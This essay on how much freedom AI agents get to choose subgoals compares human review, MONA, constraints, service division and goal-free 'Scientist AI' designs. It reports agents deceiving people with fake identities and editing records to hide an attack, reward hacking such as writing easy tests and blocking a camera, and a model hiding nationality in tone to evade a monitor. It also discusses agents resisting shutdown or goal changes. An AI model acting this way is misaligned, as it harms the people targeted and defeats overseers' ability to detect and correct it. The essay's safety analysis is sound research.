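In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. Looking for another route after a setback is good evidence that it was aiming for approval. AISI says the agent did all this to complete its task and that nobody had told it to deceive anyone. As with Hugging Face, this suggests that the agent derived a subgoal from its task.

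The set-up made such behaviour more likely. AISI had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the task's intended scope to succeed, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI is unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, so some may have thought that the targets were part of the exercise.

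The overall rate of 8% depends heavily on which models AISI chose, and it would have been much higher if every run had used Mythos 5. The runs were not fully independent either, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones. Incident logs alone would not be enough to calculate how often agents that choose their own subgoals do harm. Someone would also have to count the harmless runs in which agents had the same freedom and equally difficult tasks.

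## Decide who sets the subgoals

People can choose an agent's subgoals, share the choice with the agent, or leave it to the agent. Suppose a company wants an agent to lower the electricity bill of a frozen-food warehouse. The table lists five arrangements, from the least freedom for the agent to the most.

| Arrangement | In the warehouse |
|---|---|
| People write the subgoals | A manager tells the agent to count the lamps, get quotes for better ones and order the cheapest |
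| The agent proposes and people approve | The agent suggests new lamps and switching off the freezers at night, and the manager rejects the second idea |
| The agent looks only a short way ahead | In training, the manager rates each step by how much it should help, and the final bill has no effect |
| The agent chooses within constraints | The agent may follow any plan that keeps the freezers below −18°C |
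| The agent chooses freely | The agent may follow any plan that lowers the bill |

### People write the subgoals

People set the subgoals in hierarchical task networks, and they also did so for the language-model system that made over a million correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. This didn't hurt that system's performance, because people already knew a good strategy. When they don't know one, their subgoals can leave out the most important action. For example, if a loading door that stays open wastes most of a building's electricity, an agent with instructions only about lamps will never close it.

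Failure is easy to notice, because the agent either gets stuck or completes every subgoal while the bill stays the same.

### The agent proposes and people approve

Suppose an agent proposes 20 subgoals, each with a 1% chance of being harmful. Without review, the chance that it carries out at least one harmful subgoal is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. A reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful ones lets through one harmful subgoal per 1,000 proposed, so the chance falls to 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%.

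| Reviewer | 20 subgoals | 200 subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 87% |
| Catches half | 10% | 63% |
| Catches 90% | 2% | 18% |
| Catches 99% | 0.2% | 2% |

The calculation assumes that the proposals are independent, both in whether they are harmful and in whether the reviewer catches them. But one misunderstanding could make all 20 harmful together. If that happens 1% of the time and the reviewer judges each proposal separately, at least one will get through in 88% of those cases. Review then reduces the overall risk only from 1% to 0.88%, unless the reviewer notices the pattern and stops the whole plan. An agent can also resubmit a harmful subgoal in different words. If it does so until it has made ten attempts, and the reviewer judges each version afresh, the chance that at least one is approved is 65%.

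An agent can also pursue a harmless subgoal in a harmful way. Agents attacked Hugging Face while pursuing the reasonable-sounding subgoal "find out how the scorer works." If a reviewer approves only subgoals, the agent's actions therefore need separate limits.

Review takes time and blocks some good ideas. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 5% of harmless subgoals will reject about one in a plan of 20. Human approval can also make a system worse at its task. The writer Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, people mostly picked among the program's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

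A reviewer who approves almost everything is a warning sign. A company can test how many harmful proposals the reviewer catches by mixing known harmful ones in with the real ones. If the reviewer catches 45 out of 50, the true catch rate is probably between 78% and 97%, so the test still leaves a lot of uncertainty.

### Short-sighted agents with far-sighted approval

People can also oversee each step during training. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun proposed building AI systems out of steps that people understand, and judging whether each step is sound instead of waiting for the result. This suits tasks like long-range forecasting, where the result comes too late to learn from. However, the system can't learn methods that work for reasons nobody understands.

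Rewarding each step isn't enough to prevent cheating, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues explain in *MONA* (2025). Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards over the whole task, so an early step can pay off by making a later reward easier to get. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), removes that payoff. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximise

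reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

while MONA trains it to maximise

reward for this step + approval for this step

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much a step will help later on, and it must not depend on what actually happens afterwards. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but training favours only steps that the overseer expects to be useful.

In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a program and then the program itself. It earned one reward for tests that were valid and correct, whether or not they were thorough, and another for a program that passed them. Suppose thorough and easy tests both earn 0.9, and the program then earns 0.6 with thorough tests and 1.0 with easy ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the test-writing step on the sum of both rewards, which is 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for easy ones, so it favours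 easy tests. MONA trains that step only on the reward for the tests, which is 0.9 either way, so the model gains nothing by making them easy.

Another experiment used invented loan applications in which nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model had to rewrite each application without the nationality, then decide based on the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera.

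The table compares the results. The camera experiment percentages come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, as reported in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026).

| Task | Way to cheat | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, then a program | Write easy tests | Higher reward, worse programs | Lower reward, better programs |
| Loans | Hide the nationality in the rewritten version | Near-perfect score, using nationality | About 70%, the best possible without nationality |
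| Box and camera | Block the camera and score twice | Cheated 91.5% of the time | Cheated 0% of the time |

In the loan experiment, the model with ordinary training almost never triggered the monitor. It conveyed nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's score dropped sharply, while the MONA model's did not. Both models received the same step-by-step feedback in training, but later rewards could influence earlier steps only in the ordinary training.

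MONA's advantage disappears if approval depends on results. In a variation on the loan experiment, a frozen model made the decision, and the approval for the rewritten application depended on how well that decision turned out. The model in training again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the tone influenced the frozen model's decision.

### What a short-sighted agent loses

The loss depends on the overseer. If approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy, MONA maximises the same quantity as the equation for a state's value, so the agent acts optimally. If approval instead reflects the next state's value under an expert's imperfect policy, Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained agent does at least as well as the expert.

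But the agent probably won't learn plans whose benefits no overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer probably wouldn't have approved it in advance.

Language-model agents without such an overseer show how much foresight the overseer's approval has to supply. According to *Why Reasoning Fails To Plan* (2026), choosing the action that looks best at each step works well enough over short horizons but fails over long ones, when early actions have delayed effects.

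Heath also tested approval from a simple model trained on examples. The best resulting agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for MONA with ideal approval. This is weak evidence about safety, because an agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat, and about ability, because this agent trained for about 1,500 steps while the original agents trained for about a million.

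MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, a model sometimes wrote a program that only listed the expected answer to each test. Someone could discover this by running the program on new tests, as changing the nationality exposed the hidden signal in the loan experiment. Designers can limit the damage by making each step small, but then the overseer has more steps to judge.

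Longer schemes also remain possible. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah note in the blog post *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback* that an agent might use a single step to commit its future self to a plan. Training wouldn't reward this, but the agent's goals may differ from its reward.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for early 2025 systems, because they thought people could probably still detect and correct cheating before it did catastrophic harm. The attack on Hugging Face makes it riskier to rely on people catching cheating in time, but it doesn't show that MONA would have prevented the attack.

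### Free choice within constraints

LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes an agent that chooses its own subgoals. The agent uses a model of the world to predict the results of its actions, then picks the sequence with the lowest predicted cost. The designers fix part of the cost function, and training can change the rest. For long tasks, a higher level makes a rough plan, and the states in that plan become subgoals for the level below.

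In August 2025, LeCun responded to Hinton's warnings by saying that AI systems should be able to pursue only the objectives people give them, subject to built-in guardrails. He named submission to humans and empathy as the most important guardrails.

Such an agent cannot use any plan that the constraints exclude, including harmless ones. LeCun's paper proposes a design but does not test a complete agent, so it does not measure how much this limits the agent.

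The constraints also have to measure the right thing, which is much harder for empathy than for temperature. Even with temperature, if "below −18°C" means the reading on a thermometer, the easiest plan may be to cool only the air around the thermometer, which is like blocking the camera in the MONA experiment.

A powerful planner makes small errors in the constraints more serious. Suppose a constraint misses one in every 1,000 harmful plans. A planner that considers 10,000 harmful plans will find about ten that pass, and it will choose one of them if it costs less than the safe plans. A human reviewer who sees 20 proposals faces this problem less, unless the agent picked those 20 because they were likely to be approved. To detect the failure, the company needs a measurement that the planner doesn't use, such as the temperature of the food itself.

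### Free choice

Letting an agent choose its own subgoals doesn't rule out any plans, but the agent may choose subgoals as useless as the random ones in Ke and colleagues' maze experiments. This freedom helps most when nobody knows the steps in advance and the agent is good at finding them.

People may not notice a failure until after the harm is done, and an agent may want to tamper with the records of its actions, as some did during the Hugging Face attack. People who give an agent this much freedom therefore need records it can't edit and a way to stop it without its cooperation.

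### Divide the work among services

Several systems can share the work instead of a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposes *comprehensive AI services*, a collection of systems that each do a limited task. Together, they could do everything a general agent could, including developing new services. In the warehouse, one service might predict electricity use, another suggest plans and a third check them for food safety, while a manager decides which plan to follow.

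Passing work between services takes time and can lose information. A service given only part of the problem may also miss a solution that depends on several parts. The million-move Tower of Hanoi system completed its task through separate calls to a model, but it didn't have to discover the strategy.

Division also doesn't prevent the services from coordinating in unintended ways. In the loan experiment, ordinary training taught the model to pass the applicant's nationality to a second step that had no access to the original application. Training all the services on the same final result could produce similar hidden coordination. A designer can test for this by having a different system rewrite the messages between services without changing their plain meaning. If performance drops sharply, the services may have been using the wording to pass hidden information.

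### Build a system without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing goals altogether. It argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions available to a system. The proposed *Scientist AI* would be intelligent but have no preferences about what happens in the world, and it could only answer questions with probabilities.

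One part of the system would propose theories to explain the data. Another would average the theories' predictions, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data well. Suppose two equally good theories explain the warehouse's records, and only one predicts that a plan will spoil the food. The system would put the risk at about 50% instead of picking one theory and sounding certain.

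The Scientist AI could also check another agent's proposed actions and block any with too high a probability of harm. But a limit on each action doesn't limit the total risk. With a 1% limit, 20 independent actions with a 0.9% risk each would all pass, and the chance that at least one does harm would be about 17%. The system would need to assess the risk of the whole plan.

A Scientist AI can't carry out a task, so people or another agent still have to act on its answers. The quality of those answers is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tried the methods for generating theories only in narrow domains, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems. If the system had acquired a hidden goal, its errors might consistently favour one outcome.

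Users could also undo the design. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a program that repeatedly asks the Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, then carries out the answers. They suggest using a second copy of the Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers, but add that technical measures alone can't remove this risk.

### Why people may give agents more freedom

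An older proposal is to keep AI systems as tools. Holden Karnofsky distinguished a tool, which works out the best action and displays it, from an agent, which also carries it out. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, since it suggests a route and leaves the driving to someone else. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that tools will lose out to agents for two reasons.

Companies have an economic incentive to drop human review. If review takes up half the time a task needs, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed, and a company can go much faster without it. Reviewers also contribute less as they lose practice and can no longer keep up, until their approval is a formality.

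Reviewing subgoals instead of actions reduces this problem. If a task has 200 actions and a person needs ten seconds to check each one, reviewing them all takes over half an hour. Reviewing ten subgoals for 30 seconds each takes five minutes, though the reviewer might then miss a harmful action.

Gwern's other reason is that agents will be more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think will learn more than one that can't. An agent can also behave exactly like a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. This assumes the agent has learned when not to act.

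The argument about intelligence supports less freedom than it may seem to. Many of Gwern's examples are choices within a computation, such as which part of an image to examine closely, and a system can make those choices without being free to seek money or passwords. The economic argument is stronger, particularly when the company benefits from the speed and other people bear the risk. But it predicts pressure to remove restrictions and doesn't show that they can't last. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change.

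### Whether planning requires wanting

Nate Soares (2023) gives a different reason why restrictions might fail. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, he argues that long plans keep running into unexpected obstacles, so an AI has to keep returning to its target to succeed. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", which implies nothing about feelings and resembles the first two parts of the test for holding a subgoal. He adds that the target may not be the one people trained the AI to pursue, in which case their attempts to shut it down would be another obstacle to reaching it.

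A commenter replied that a system can be good at working out how to achieve a goal without wanting it. People could ask it at each moment which action would best achieve X, then ask the same about Y. If changing the request changes the plan, people can control what the system pursues, contrary to what the usual arguments about danger assume.

Another commenter imagined a six-month project in which a person rates each hour of the AI's work by how much it seems to help. The AI might learn to want good ratings for the next hour without wanting anything six months away. MONA uses the same idea, and experiments with MONA support it on tasks with a few steps. No one knows yet whether it would work over six months.

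Soares goes too far in calling long-horizon success without wanting "a contradiction" or at least "an extreme surprise". The claim is right about the whole system, since a planner in a program that repeatedly queries it for the next action and carries that action out will return to its target after each obstacle. That doesn't mean the planner has a goal of its own. A navigation app finds a way around a closed road without preferring one destination to another, and the driver can change the destination at any time.

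Separating planning from goals doesn't make the plans safe, though. If someone asks for the cheapest way to lower the warehouse's bill, a planner with no goals of its own might still suggest disabling the temperature alarm. Training may also end the separation, because rewarding a system for final results over long tasks may give it goals that persist regardless of the request.

Changing the request halfway through a task can test for this. For example, the manager could tell the warehouse agent to stop saving electricity and start reducing food waste. If the agent takes its goal from the request, it should drop any subgoals that don't help reduce waste. If it keeps lowering the bill or tries to prevent the change, it has a goal that the manager doesn't control. The test is more informative if ignoring the change would help the agent achieve its old goal and the agent has no reason to think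 it's being tested.
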